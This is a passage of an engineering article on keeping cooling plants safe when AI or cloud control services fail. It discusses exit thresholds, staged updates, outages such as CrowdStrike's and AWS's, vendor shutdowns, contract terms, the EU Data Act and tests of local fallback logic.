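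One large difference between a prediction and a measurement may mean only that a cloud passed or a lecture hall filled up. Averaging the differences over an hour or more removes much of this scatter. The service should send its predictions with its commands, so that a program on site can compare them with measurements without relying on the vendor to report its own errors.

Energy use has to be compared with a baseline, because a plant uses more electricity in hot weather whether the AI or the local rules control it. Alternating daily between the two, as in the Trane trials, provides that baseline, but doing so permanently would give up half the savings. Running the local rules one day in ten would give up a tenth of the savings, reducing a 10% saving to 9%.

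Running the rules on fewer days makes detection slower. Suppose daily energy totals, after matching for weather and load, still scatter by about 10%. In a month with three days under the rules and 27 under the service, the comparison is uncertain by about 6 percentage points. If the service goes from saving 10% to wasting 5%, the change is likely to show within that month. If the saving only halves, to 5%, equally good evidence would take most of a year to collect.

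Temperature and total energy can both look normal while the plant loses its reserve, because local controllers compensate for a developing fault, for example by speeding up a pump when a filter clogs. Mainali (2026), in *The Hidden Signals Inside a Liquid-Cooling System*, recommends tracking how hard pumps and valves must work to hold a temperature. A pump that needed 60% speed in March and needs 85% for the same flow in August has lost much of its margin, although the coolant is as cold as before.

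### When to leave AI control

Unlike the automatic exit in the Trane trials, a test on prediction errors can trigger while the plant is still within its limits. It is hard to decide how large an error should trigger it.

A hypothetical plant computes the average difference between measured and predicted water temperature every hour. When the model is working correctly, these hourly averages are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5°C. Then a fault makes the water warmer than predicted by a further 0.1°C every hour. The plant can tolerate water up to 1.5°C warmer than predicted.

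| Exit rule | False exits per year of AI control | Typical time from fault to exit | Excess warmth by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour above 1.0°C | 199 | 6 hours | 0.6°C |
| One hour above 1.5°C | 12 | 11 hours | 1.1°C |
| One hour above 2.0°C | 0.3 | 16 hours | 1.6°C |
| Two hours in a row above 1.0°C | 4 | 11 hours | 1.1°C |

The 1.0°C rule catches the fault by a wide margin, but a healthy service would trigger it about every 44 hours. If someone needs a day to investigate each exit and switch the service back on, the plant would spend about a third of its time on local rules. Staff would probably start switching it back on without investigating. CISA notes that false alarms can cause unnecessary downtime and distract operators, leading to further errors.

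The 2.0°C rule almost never produces a false exit, but it typically acts after the plant has passed its tolerance. Requiring two consecutive hours above 1.0°C has the same delay as requiring a single hour above 1.5°C, with about a third as many false exits.

In a real plant, one bad hour makes another more likely, because a warm front can throw off the model's predictions for a whole afternoon. The two-hour rule will therefore produce more false exits than the table gives. The operators should set the threshold from several months of the plant's own records, including a hot spell, and test it by adding artificial faults to those records.

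A sudden fault needs a separate, faster rule. In the fouled-chiller example, the water warms by 1.3°C an hour, so it exceeds the tolerance before two hourly averages are available. The BMS catches such a fault with an ordinary high-temperature limit, which it checks every few seconds.

Switching from AI to local control also doesn't fix every fault. The local sequence of operations responds to measured load, so it can start a second chiller when the first is fouled. But if the AI and the local sequence share a faulty sensor, the sequence will act on the same wrong readings until staff replace or bypass the sensor. If an intruder has the vendor's account, the switch to local control has to stay in force until someone on site reverses it, as in the Trane trials. Otherwise, the next command could undo it.

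### One service behind many sites

Suppose that 100 buildings each run their own control rules, and each has a bad control day once in 100 days, at random. On an average day, one building has a bad day. If all 100 instead depend on one service that has a bad day equally often, they all have their bad days together, about once in 100 days. The average number of failures is the same, but a contractor who can visit five sites a day can reach one building the same day and needs 20 days to reach 100.

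Customers are already moving towards shared services. In March 2026, Phaidra announced that it was extending its cooling software to all the liquid-cooled data centers of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing. Phaidra didn't explain in the announcement how it would release updates to those data centers.

When a shared service trains a separate model on each plant's data, a bad overnight training run may affect only one plant, while an error in the shared code affects them all. Drift usually develops at different times in different plants, so simultaneous failures are more likely to come from a bad update or a compromised account.

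Duplicate computers don't protect against faulty code that they all run. In August 2019, Amazon's cloud business lost part of a Tokyo data center to overheating, although the cooling control system ran on several computers. According to Computer Business Review, switching from one computer to another triggered a bug in a supplier's code, which set off so many messages between the controls and the equipment that the system stopped responding.

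Staged rollout limits how many sites get an update before anyone knows whether it works. A vendor with 100 sites might update one, then ten, then the remaining 89, and wait between stages. If a fault appears during the first wait, only one site returns to its local rules.

When an update goes out in stages, the wait between stages has to be longer than a fault takes to appear. A one-week stage would have ended before the Nest bug appeared. Google's release notes show that Nest sent another version that December to European thermostats and a limited number in North America, and to the rest in January. They don't show whether the faulty version had also gone out in stages.

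A cooling update released in April might work for three months and fail in the first heat wave, long after it has reached every site. The first sites to receive an update should therefore include some in hot climates, some close to full load and at least one of each main plant design. If the same account can issue updates and control the rollout, an attacker who compromises it can bypass the stages, so a different person should have to approve each one.

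### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

CrowdStrike, a security company, sells Falcon, software that runs deep inside customers' computers and looks for attacks. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) states that the company released a faulty update for Windows computers at 04:09 UTC on July 19 and withdrew it at 05:27. In those 78 minutes, the update reached enough machines to disrupt hospitals and airlines. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* cites Microsoft's estimate that the update affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total.

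The update consisted of new detection rules. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the number of inputs. The definition of one type of rule listed 21, but the software on the customer's computer supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted any value for the 21st, so the software never tried to read it. One of the new rules required a specific value there, so the software read past the end of its list and Windows crashed.

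CrowdStrike checked every update with a program before release, but the program passed the rule because it also assumed 21 inputs. Tests during development had missed the problem because they accepted any value in the 21st place, and four earlier releases, between March and April, had worked. A cooling service can fail in the same way if its checks share an assumption with its model, or if it has run only in conditions that never exposed the error.

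CrowdStrike already released its main software in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. The detection rules, which the company classed as configuration data rather than code, skipped these stages. A vendor could easily treat a newly trained cooling model the same way, since it too is a file of numbers, but a new model can change the plant's behavior as much as new code can.

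Falcon's fault stopped the computers it ran on, and it took ten days to bring about 99% of the affected type of installation back online. A cooling plant can recover within minutes if its cloud service can write only setpoints, because the service can't crash the chillers' controllers and the BMS can reject its commands and return to the local rules. The plant doesn't have that protection if the service can edit controller programs or updates the gateway's software automatically.

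However, detection would probably be slower. Millions of crashed computers are obvious, but a setpoint two degrees too high may not trigger an alarm until the weather turns hot. A vendor might need days to learn that its update was bad, and by then a rollout without long waits would have reached every customer.

After the incident, CrowdStrike began releasing detection rules in stages, waiting at each stage to collect data, and gave customers more control over when and where to install them. A cooling plant's operator could ask for the same control and keep last month's version until other sites had tried the new one. This is simple for code but conflicts with daily retraining, because a model held back for a month misses that month's changes in the plant. One compromise is to delay code changes but let the model retrain, with an on-site program that restores the previous day's model if the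 new one predicts temperatures less accurately.

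## Losing the cloud host or the vendor

When the model runs on a cloud host, an outage there stops the supply of setpoints even if nothing is wrong with the model. Most outages last hours, and a plant with working local rules can run on them until the service returns. A vendor that closes, drops a product or falls out with a customer can end the service permanently, and the owner then has to replace it or run the plant without it.

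### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing from groups of data centers that it calls regions. Its Northern Virginia region began to fail at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19, 2025, and took about fourteen and a half hours to recover. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to DNS, the system computers use to look up the network address for a name.

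The fault was in the software that updates the addresses of DynamoDB, a database. One program wrote plans listing the current addresses, and three copies of a second program applied them. Each copy checked once, before it started, that its plan was newer than the one in force. That night one copy ran so slowly that its check was out of date by the time it acted, and it replaced a new plan with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old plan in a routine clean-up, which left the database's name with no address. The software could not repair the empty record, so engineers repaired it by hand. The same kind of error occurs when a gateway delivers an old setpoint after an outage.

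Many of AWS's own services use DynamoDB, so the trouble spread to them. The effect on a cooling service in that region would have depended on which parts of AWS it used.

| What a cooling service might use | Trouble in the region | Likely effect on the service |
|---|---|---|
| Servers already running | None | It goes on computing setpoints |
| The DynamoDB database | 2 hours 52 minutes | It misses about 34 five-minute cycles if it keeps readings or settings there |
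| New servers | About 14 hours | It may be unable to replace a crashed server or add one for retraining |
| Sign-in to the AWS console | About 1.5 hours | The vendor's engineers may be unable to inspect it |
| AWS support cases | 2 hours 52 minutes | The vendor can't report a problem or follow its progress |

A cooling plant loses little money in such an outage if its local rules work. If a plant uses 500 kW under those rules and the service cuts that by 10%, losing the service for 14.5 hours adds 725 kWh, which costs about $70 at 10 cents per kWh.

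Some customers were affected for much longer than the fault lasted. AWS's Redshift, a service for analyzing data, gives its machines temporary credentials that need renewing. When some of these expired during the outage, automated software tried to replace the machines but couldn't start new ones. AWS finished restoring the machines more than 28 hours after the outage began. A gateway with a short-lived password could get stuck in a similar way if the password expires while the vendor's login service is down.

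Recovery can also fail because every device reconnects at once. After the database came back, the system that manages AWS's physical servers tried to renew its link to all of them. The renewals took so long that they timed out and rejoined the queue, and engineers had to limit incoming work and restart machines to clear the backlog. A vendor with 10,000 gateways could have the same problem on a smaller scale. If each gateway waits a random time up to ten minutes before reconnecting, the vendor's servers get about 17 requests per second instead of 10,000 at once.

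### Smart beds with no offline mode

Eight Sleep's Pod beds heat and cool the sleeper. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1243*, a cloud-hosted learning algorithm reportedly regulates the temperature, and during the AWS outage the beds kept their previous settings and users couldn't control them. 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People’s $2,700 Smartbeds* describes users stuck with the heat on high or the bed in a sitting position, and one who had to unplug hers. These are customers' accounts, and they don't show how many beds were affected.

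BNN Bloomberg's *Smart bed company reveals new outage mode after AWS crash* (2025) reports that the company's chief executive apologized on the Monday and that customers began receiving an "outage mode" on the Tuesday. Because the company delivered the mode so quickly, the beds probably already had the hardware for local control but lacked the software.

A cooling plant may also hold its last settings at first, but its watchdog then switches it back to local rules, and staff can change a setpoint on the chiller's panel. Eight Sleep's customers had no such automatic fallback or manual control until the company wrote the outage mode.

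### When cooling depends on the servers it cools

Two systems have a circular dependency when each needs the other to work. For example, a data center's cooling plant may need a control program that runs on the servers the plant cools.

For example, suppose a dip in the power supply stops the chillers. The servers keep running on batteries, and the room heats up until the servers shut down to protect themselves, along with the control program. If only that program can start the chillers, they stay off, and the servers can't safely restart in the hot room. If rules in the plant can also start them, the plant only runs less efficiently until the room cools and the control program comes back.

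Such a loop can go unnoticed for years because both halves work as long as both are already running. Gamble and Gao do not say whether the program that controls a Google data center's cooling can run in that same data center. The data center's on-site backup rules would keep such a loop from stopping the cooling.

A more likely danger is that the fallback, or the staff's access to it, depends on the servers. Facebook, now Meta, had this problem with its network in October 2021. Facebook (2021) explains that during routine maintenance, engineers issued a command meant to measure the capacity of its backbone, the private network that links its data centers. The command disconnected the whole backbone, and a bug kept a program from blocking it.

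Facebook's DNS servers, which sit in smaller facilities, stop advertising their addresses to the internet when they lose contact with the data centers. This works when one facility loses contact, because users go to another. In the October 2021 outage, every facility lost contact at once and stopped advertising, so nobody could reach the DNS servers even though they were still running. A chiller that shuts down when it loses contact with the BMS carries the same risk. The plant can tolerate losing one chiller this way, but a building network failure would stop them all.

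The engineers then found that many of their repair tools needed DNS. According to an unnamed source cited by Krebs on Security (2021), a security news site, staff inside the buildings could not open internal tools either, because the tools used the company's lost domain names. Facebook's separate emergency network, called out-of-band access, was also down, and Facebook does not explain why. Slabbert (2021), in a message to a mailing list for network engineers titled *Re: Better description of what happened*, asks how far the emergency network depended on the main one.

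Facebook sent people to the data centers, but strict security made the buildings hard to enter and the equipment inside difficult to change, even by hand. Facebook still judged the security worth the delay, because it helps every day and such outages are rare. A cooling plant may have to choose differently, because its staff may have only minutes before the servers overheat.

Power use at individual data centers reportedly fell by tens of megawatts during the outage, and engineers brought services back gradually because a sudden return might have put the electrical systems at risk. A 30 MW drop removes about 8,500 tons of cooling load, which returns when the servers resume work. If the remote control service is on the same failed network, the local rules have to handle both the drop and the return.

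### Tracing a loop

An engineer can find a circular dependency by starting with the controller, the system that checks its users' logins and the system that looks up network names. For each one, the engineer lists what it needs to keep running and what staff need to restart or repair it, then does the same for everything listed. A chain of dependencies is safe if it ends at something in the plant that needs only electricity and water, and circular if it returns to an item already on it.

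Here is a shortened result for an imaginary data center:

| Item | Needs to keep running | Staff need, to restart or repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Chiller controller | Power, water flow | A start command from the BMS |
| BMS | Power, a server in the plant room | An operator's login |
| Login system | Servers in hall 2, name lookup | An administrator's login |
| Name lookup | Servers in hall 2 | Remote access to hall 2 |
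| Hall 2 | Power, cooling from the chillers | A door badge, which the login system checks |

Restarting a chiller requires the BMS, the BMS requires a login, the login requires servers in hall 2, and those servers require the chiller. The first column of needs does not show this loop because a running chiller doesn't need a login. There is another loop at the door of hall 2, where anyone entering to repair the login system needs a badge that the same system has to approve.

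Each dependency loop can be broken at a single point, usually cheaply. A start button on the chiller's panel and an operator account stored in the BMS itself, with its password in a sealed envelope, both let staff work without the login system. A mechanical key opens the door without electronic access control. Fixed network addresses within the plant let the gateway and the BMS communicate without name lookup. Repair instructions should also be kept on paper, because a wiki page on a server in hall 2 is part of the loop.

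The tracing should include less obvious items such as the clock devices use to check timestamps, the certificates that prove a server's identity and the phone system staff would use to call a contractor. The firewall's log of outgoing connections can show dependencies nobody wrote down.

An owner can't trace a supplier's internal dependencies in this way. During the AWS outage, Redshift users in every region lost one way of logging in for about an hour and a half, because a defect made Redshift use a login service in Northern Virginia. Customers whose accounts were stored in the database could still log in. A customer in Frankfurt could not have seen that dependency in advance, so it is safest to assume that everything offsite can fail together.

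AWS's support system moved to a second region as designed, and it could bypass the program that checked customers' accounts if that program failed to respond. The program returned wrong responses instead, so the system locked out legitimate customers. A plant has the same weakness if it has a watchdog but doesn't test the commands it receives.

### Insteon's shutdown and the old Nest thermostats

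Insteon sold light switches, thermostats and sensors for almost two decades, with a hub in the home to link them. The newsletter Stacey on IoT reports that Insteon's parent company moved its assets to a new legal entity on March 22, 2022, to sell them and pay creditors. On April 12, the new entity wrote to companies with claims. The app stopped working within days, but customers did not learn about the transfer until the following week, by email. According to Hackaday's *Insteon Abruptly Shuts Down, Users Left Smart-Home-Less* (2022), Insteon's website still listed all services as working.

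Sources disagree about what still worked in customers' homes. Home Assistant's *For Insteon users* (2022), a post from a project that makes home-control software, states that the devices could communicate locally but that automations no longer ran. In TinkerTry's *InsteOFF* (2022), an owner reports that his light switches and his sunset, midnight and sunrise programs still worked, although the app was dead. He expected this to last at least until the clocks changed in November. Most likely, schedules already stored in a hub kept running, but owners could no longer change them through the app.

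Many customers made things worse by resetting the hub to its factory settings, a common response to a lost connection. A reset hub had to contact Insteon's servers and check their certificates before it would work again. The servers no longer existed, so most of these hubs became useless. A cooling gateway could have the same flaw. Before buying one, an owner should find out whether a technician can reset it and set it up again without an internet connection.

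Customers whose hubs still worked could keep using their devices, because the hubs accepted local commands and volunteers had already written software for them. Home Assistant, running on a computer in the home, could control the devices, pair new ones and replace the app's functions.

Google ended support for its oldest Nest thermostats, from 2011 to 2014, on October 25, 2025. It warned owners by email, and iDrop News' *Google Ending Support for 1st and 2nd Gen Nest Thermostats* quotes its explanation that it could not move the older models to its new platform. Owners can no longer change the temperature from a phone or with a voice assistant, but Google's *Upcoming end of support for Nest Learning Thermostats (1st and 2nd gen)* says they can still adjust it and edit schedules on the thermostat itself. The heating therefore works much as before, and owners can still change its settings without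 the other software that Insteon's customers needed.

They did lose one protection, an emergency heating shut-off triggered by Nest Protect, a smoke and carbon monoxide alarm. Google's *End of support for Nest Learning Thermostats (1st & 2nd gen)* says the shut-off no longer works because the alarm and thermostat are no longer connected. People who bought the alarm for safety may not have realized that this feature depended on continued support. A building owner should check whether any alarm or shutdown passes through the vendor's system and, if so, replace that connection with wiring or local logic.

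Google also warns that a thermostat may still show "Connected" after it has been removed from the app, and that it continues to send diagnostic logs. The owner therefore can't tell from the display whether the service is still available.

### The Deye inverters

A vendor can also disable equipment while it and the cloud host are still in business. In November 2024, some solar inverters made by the Chinese manufacturer Deye stopped working and displayed a message telling owners to contact a supplier. Inverters convert the current from solar panels into the kind a house uses, so some owners lost their electricity.

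heise online's *Photovoltaics* has statements from both of the main companies. Deye says that a few inverters in the United States showed the message, and that nobody there controlled them remotely. In its account, each inverter regularly checks its own authorization, and the message appears automatically if the check fails. Deye says it designed the check to keep uncertified products off markets where they could be unsafe. Sol-Ark, an American company that sells inverters made by Deye under its own brand, says that the inverters in question were Deye-branded units sold without authorization and that it has no control over what Deye does.

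Other reports suggest a commercial motive. *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*, an article on the German technology blog BornCity, reports that Sol-Ark has had exclusive American sales rights since 2018 and went to court over Deye-branded units that other companies sold there. EG4 Electronics (2024) said the messages on the inverters referred to exclusivity agreements. EG4 has an interest in the matter because it competes with Sol-Ark, but Deye's own account also describes a check on where its inverters may be sold.

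It is unclear how many inverters stopped or where. BornCity cites user reports from Canada, Puerto Rico and Panama, which conflict with Deye's claim that only units in the United States were involved. An unconfirmed reader comment on the blog describes 16 days without electricity or water in Costa Rica until Deye supplied a code. BornCity also corrected an early claim that Sol-Ark's own inverters were among those disabled.

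Whether a person in China stopped the inverter remotely or a program inside it did makes little difference to the owner. In both cases, the manufacturer decided, in advance or at the time, that the equipment should not run, and the owner could not overrule it. The difference does affect how an owner can prevent a shutdown. BornCity interprets Sol-Ark's statement to mean that inverters without an internet connection kept working, which suggests that blocking the connection would have helped. Blocking it would not help against a check that runs entirely inside the device, or one that stops the device when it can't reach a server.

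These were failures in single homes. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that no one is known to have used Chinese-made inverters to shut down part of a European power grid.

### Commercial buildings

Public accounts of a large building or data center permanently losing its AI control service are hard to find. Henze, Kircher and Braun (2024) provide the nearest evidence in *Why Has Advanced Commercial HVAC Control Not Yet Achieved Its Promise?*, a paper based on a workshop of researchers and companies. To their knowledge, Siemens ended its work on predictive control for commercial buildings around 2016, and Johnson Controls dissolved its team around 2019. The paper describes the end of development work and mentions no customer who lost a running service, but the two cases show that an owner can't assume a product line will last just because its maker is large.

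Smaller companies now sell much of this kind of control. Henze and colleagues say that most of those at the workshop were at an early stage and that their long-term profitability was uncertain. Some also rely on other companies to collect the building's data, and those companies could close too. Chillers often run for 20 years or more, so a plant may outlast several vendors.

Replacing a vendor can take a lot of work. Henze and colleagues cite a project that needed ten person-months of engineering to put predictive control on two floors of one office building. A new vendor should need less time if the owner can hand over a good description of the plant, but may have to start again if only the old vendor had one.

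### What an owner needs to hold

An owner who wants to survive the loss of a vendor needs the following items, on site or in an account that the vendor doesn't control:

| Item | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Local logic | The current sequence of operations, the programs in the controllers, and the software for editing them |
| Point list | Every sensor and setpoint, with its address, unit, permitted range and BACnet slot |
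| Data | All readings and commands, with times and a record of which system was in control |
| Credentials | Administrator passwords for the BMS, the gateway and the controllers |
| Documentation | Operating limits and the reasons for them, calibration records, network drawings |

The local logic keeps the building cool, and the other items mainly determine how quickly a new service can start. The point list is the easiest to neglect. A tag such as "CH1-T4" may be clear only to the vendor's engineer. If the list doesn't say that the value is the temperature of water leaving chiller 1, in Fahrenheit, someone has to go to the chiller to find out. A new vendor would also have to rediscover the problems the old one had solved, such as the mismatched units at the Trane sites.

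Storing the data is cheap. A plant with 2,000 sensors, each read every five minutes, produces about 210 million readings a year, which take up 3.4 gigabytes at 16 bytes each.

The most valuable part of this record is the data from periods under AI control, the only data the Trane team ended up using for training. A new vendor that gets only data from rule-based control, even years of it, may have to repeat the old vendor's experiments on the working plant. The record must include the commands as well as the sensor readings, because the readings alone don't show which settings produced them.

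The owner needs the passwords to the control system and has to remove the vendor's accounts when the contract ends. If the service stops without relinquishing its last BACnet command, someone on site also has to clear that command.

### Contract terms for leaving

The cases above suggest that a contract should require the vendor to send the owner a full data export at regular intervals, such as every month, in a format that other software can read. A promise to hand over data when the contract ends would not have helped Insteon's customers, who learned of the company's end only after its servers had gone offline. The contract should also require at least as much notice of termination as the owner needs to find and install a replacement. If that takes five months, a 30-day notice period leaves the owner without the service for about four months.

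The Deye case supports a contract term that bars the vendor from disabling on-site equipment for any reason, including an unpaid bill or a dispute with a distributor. The vendor could still stop sending new setpoints to an owner who doesn't pay, and the owner would lose the savings but could keep cooling the building. Because the Nest thermostats lost an emergency function along with their app, the contract should also list everything that stops when the service ends.

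Another company may buy the vendor and drop the product, so the contract should bind that company and let the owner end the contract early without a penalty. The vendor may also fail to pay its cloud host, which would stop the service even if the owner has paid every bill. An owner with enough bargaining power could ask for the right to pay the host directly for a few months while moving to another service.

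A contract gives little protection once the vendor has no money or staff. A liquidator may owe the owner damages and still have nobody who can explain the software. The owner should rely on terms that take effect while the vendor still has money and staff, such as the monthly export.

### The EU Data Act

Owners in the European Union also have legal rights under the Data Act (Regulation 2023/2854), most of which has applied since September 12, 2025. Part of the act covers connected products, meaning equipment that collects data about its use or surroundings and can transmit it, which would normally include a networked chiller. The company that holds the data must give the user, such as the owner or a tenant who leases the machine, any readily available data free of charge and, where relevant and feasible, continuously and in real time. The user can also have the data sent to another company,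 such as a rival control service. Products that go on the market after September 12, 2026 must also be designed to give the user direct access to the data, where relevant and technically feasible.

This right covers raw and lightly processed data, such as temperatures and flows, and the information needed to interpret them. It does not cover conclusions the vendor derives from the data through its own substantial investment, so an owner probably can't use it to demand a trained model. Products and related services from companies with fewer than 50 staff and low turnover are mostly exempt, and many start-ups are that small.

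Another part of the Act covers switching between data processing services, which include many cloud services. The contract may require at most two months' notice from the customer. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is not technically feasible. The customer must have at least another 30 days to retrieve data. From January 12, 2027, providers may not charge for switching. A service built mostly to order for one customer is exempt from some of these duties, including the ban on charges, and the provider of a cooling service adapted to one plant might claim that exemption. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed lighter rules for some older contracts, so owners may need to check the current text.

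The switching rules cover data that the customer's use of the service generates, but exclude the provider's trade secrets and intellectual property. An owner can therefore expect to get the readings and commands back, but perhaps not the model. The Act also doesn't require a vendor to stay in business. If it had applied to Insteon, customers would have had a right to their data but no working server to download it from.

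### Software escrow and model weights

In a software escrow arrangement, the vendor deposits its program's source code with an independent agent, who releases it to the customer after an event named in the contract, such as the vendor's insolvency or the end of support. Whether the agent can release the code during an insolvency depends on the contract and local law.

Insteon's shutdown shows why source code might not be enough. Stacey on IoT argues that a connected product "is far more than its source code". A buyer of Insteon's code would still have had to pay for servers, write updates and rebuild the links to other companies' products, with no obvious income to cover the cost. Hackaday adds that the certificates and documentation were also tied up in the liquidation. A useful deposit for a cooling service would need to include the source code, instructions for building and running it,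 a list of the outside services it uses, and everything that prepares data for the model.

Model weights, the numbers that a neural network learns in training, are especially easy to mistake for the whole system. The network takes in an unlabelled list of numbers in a fixed order, and developers usually rescale each one first:

scaled value = (reading − average in the training data) ÷ standard deviation in the training data

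Suppose the chilled water in the training data averaged 45°F with a standard deviation of 1.5°F. Normalization converts a reading of 46.5°F to 1.0. A new engineer who has the weights but doesn't know about this step would feed the network 46.5, which corresponds to water at about 115°F. The network would still produce a prediction, with no sign of the mistake in the output. Swapping two inputs would be even harder to notice.

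In the Trane trials, a copy of the model's weights would not have included the rules for choosing the number of chillers, the limits, the search through candidate settings or the tests for new models. With daily retraining, a yearly escrow deposit would hold weights up to 12 months old. To restart the service, an engineer would need the program that cleans the readings and retrains the model, plus the plant's recent data.

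Escrow can't keep the cooling running on the day a vendor fails, because releasing and rebuilding the software takes time. It can only bring back the savings later, and a single building may not save enough to pay engineers to maintain the software. Escrow makes more sense for an operator with many plants.

A cheaper option is to copy the service's control patterns into local rules while it is still running. Henze and colleagues describe a trial at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in which a remote server set the supply-air temperature and fan speed of four rooftop cooling units for 31 days. The team estimated that the units used about 40% less energy in mild autumn weather. The laboratory's facilities engineers then programmed schedules that imitate the predictive controller by adjusting the supply-air temperature according to the outdoor temperature. The schedules achieved much of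 the saving with far less complexity.

The method could work for chilled water too. If the records show that a service usually chose 46°F when it was 60°F outside and 43°F when it was 90°F, an engineer could write:

setpoint = 46 − 0.1 × (outdoor temperature − 60)

The BMS can run this rule without a model or an internet connection. The rule would lose the savings that come from responding to anything besides the outdoor temperature, and it needs revising as the equipment ages. But the owner can read it, change it and keep it whatever happens to the vendor.

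## Whether the local fallback still works

Every plan for losing a remote service, whether for an hour or permanently, depends on the local controls being able to run the plant. The old control logic can take over only if it is still installed, matches the plant as it is now, and starts from a state it can handle. Someone also has to notice when any of these conditions stops being true, which may happen while the remote service is running well.

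### The old logic is still installed

Google kept on-site rules as a backup, and the Trane trials used theirs every other day. In other plants, the rules can be lost or left untuned by accident. A contractor who replaces a failed controller may load an old copy of its program. An engineer who finds the local sequence and the cloud service writing to the same setpoint may switch the sequence off to end the conflict, then forget to turn it back on. In a new building, the vendor may tune the AI mode but leave the local sequence at factory defaults.

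The switch back to the local rules also relies on software. Engineers revised the on-site program several times during the Trane trials. A change like that could break the switch while AI control kept working, and the fault would appear only when the system tried to hand control back.

A backup can also be present but unusable. On December 18, 2022, four chillers failed at an Alibaba Cloud data center in Hong Kong. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Service Outage in Zone C of the China (Hong Kong) Region*, engineers followed the contingency plan and switched to four standby chillers, but this didn't help because the standby chillers used the same water circuit, which had air in it. After bleeding out the air, engineers still couldn't start the chillers one at a time because they were configured as a cluster. Separating them took 3 hours and 32 minutes, and all four were running again about ten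 hours after the first alarm. Qu (2022), in *Alibaba cloud services unit’s review finds system breakdown a week ago*, reports that the outage lasted more than 24 hours at some customer sites.

Alibaba Cloud mentions no AI service in its account, but a plant under AI control could have the same two faults. A routine test that started one standby chiller on its own would have revealed the cluster setting, but not the shared circuit, which was normally full of water. Finding the shared circuit takes a list of what each machine depends on.

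Shared causes like this can cause more failures than all other causes combined. *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides on safety equipment by Lundteigen and Rausand, gives an example with three identical devices, of which at least two must work. If 10% of each device's failures come from a cause that disables all three, that cause accounts for about 87% of the average chance that the set fails when needed.

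### The old logic matches the present plant

Suppose a plant had two 500 kW chillers when the AI service started. Two years later the load has grown to 1,200 kW, and the owner adds a third. The vendor adds the new chiller to the service's equipment list, but nobody edits the sequence of operations. When the connection fails and the BMS clears the service's commands, the third chiller stops because no local rule calls for it. The other two run at full output and fall 200 kW short. A loop holding 20 cubic metres of water would warm by 6 K in about 42 minutes, even though the third chiller still works.

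Valves cause similar trouble. If the owner adds a bypass valve that only the service operates, the valve may stay where the service last put it. If it is left partly open, some of the chilled water flows straight back to the chillers, and the local sequence has no rule for closing the valve.

The sequence may also depend on sensors that the service ignores. In the Trane trials, the neural networks used 50 of the 176 available readings. A fault in one of the other 126 would not have affected the software's choices, so nobody watching its performance would have seen a problem. Luo and colleagues don't say how many of those 126 the older rules needed.

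AI control can also hide a sensor fault. Suppose a chiller's internal sensor reads 2°F too low, so it shows 45°F when the water is at 47°F. A service that learns from the sensor in the shared pipe will set the chiller to 43°F to get 45°F water. If the sequence then takes over with its usual setpoint of 45°F, the water warms to 47°F, two degrees over the limit. The sequence has not changed, but the service had been compensating for a fault that nobody had repaired.

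### The old logic starts from a state it can handle

Much of the saving from AI control comes from running closer to the limits. At times, the Trane software kept the chilled water at its upper limit of 45°F. If cooling falls 300 kW short, a 20 cubic metre loop that starts at 42°F takes nearly eight minutes to reach 45°F. If the service has already let the water warm to 45°F, the temperature exceeds the limit at once.

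Running fewer machines has a similar effect. At a load of 480 kW, a service might run one 500 kW chiller because that is cheaper than running two. The plant then has 20 kW to spare. ASHRAE's rule for screw and scroll chillers would have started the second at 400 kW, leaving 520 kW to spare at this load. If the service fails and the load then jumps by 100 kW, the plant is 80 kW short until the second chiller starts. Over 15 minutes, the shortfall would warm a large chilled-water plant holding 20 cubic metres of water by less than one degree, which can be harmless. It would warm a small liquid-cooling loop holding one cubic metre by about 17 degrees, which can be dangerous.

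AI control doesn't always reduce the margin. Google's early system recommended spreading the load over more machines, which leaves each with more spare capacity. But each time a vendor widens the service's operating range, as Google planned to, the backup rules may have to take over in conditions that earlier tests didn't cover.

Staff at Microsoft's data centers in Sydney could not restart every chiller by hand in time. DatacenterDynamics' *Staffing levels* reports that on August 30, 2023, lightning struck electrical equipment 18 miles away, and the voltage dip stopped chillers at several data centers. Some restarted automatically, but 13 did not, so staff went up to the roofs to restart them by hand, one data center after another. By the time they reached the last five chillers, the water was so hot that the chillers' built-in protection against damage blocked the restart.

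Those five chillers cooled two data halls, which had seven chillers in total and needed at least four running. Staff remotely shut down the servers still running there to let the water cool, and the chillers were working again about three and a half hours after the dip. Microsoft changed its procedure so that staff restart the chillers with the greatest heat load first, and it updated the software that should have restarted them automatically. Ron Davis of the Uptime Institute, which assesses data centers, says he has been involved in a similar incident.

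The chillers' protection worked as designed, but it also kept them from restarting because the water was too hot. The highest water temperature at which a chiller can start is therefore one of the limits on the fallback for a plant under AI control. The watchdog and the local rules have to act early enough to start the chillers before the water gets that hot.

### Someone would notice

A hidden failure is a fault that has no effect until something needs the failed part. If a valve in daily use sticks, the temperature changes and an alarm sounds, but a valve used only by the fallback sequence can stay stuck for years. Lundteigen and Rausand note that such a failure may go undetected until the next test or real need.

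Software fallbacks hide faults in the same way. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* describes an outage at Amazon's shopping website around 2001. The web servers read shipping speeds from a temporary local store, or cache, and if the cache failed, they queried the main database. This worked for months. Then the caches all failed at around the same time, every server queried the database at once, and the database locked up. This took down the whole website and Amazon's warehouses worldwide, which used the same database.

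A test on one web server would have passed. Similarly, moving one chiller in a cooling plant to local control doesn't show what happens when ten switch over together and all start to ramp up.

For this reason Amazon almost never uses fallbacks and prefers to make the main system more reliable. A cooling plant needs a fallback because it has to keep running when its internet connection fails. For systems that can't avoid a fallback, AWS advises using it in normal operation as often as possible, so that it becomes as dependable as the main system.

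### How often to test

Functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with protective equipment such as emergency shutdown valves, has a standard approximation for hidden failures. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from the UK's workplace safety regulator, uses it:

average chance of being unready = failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

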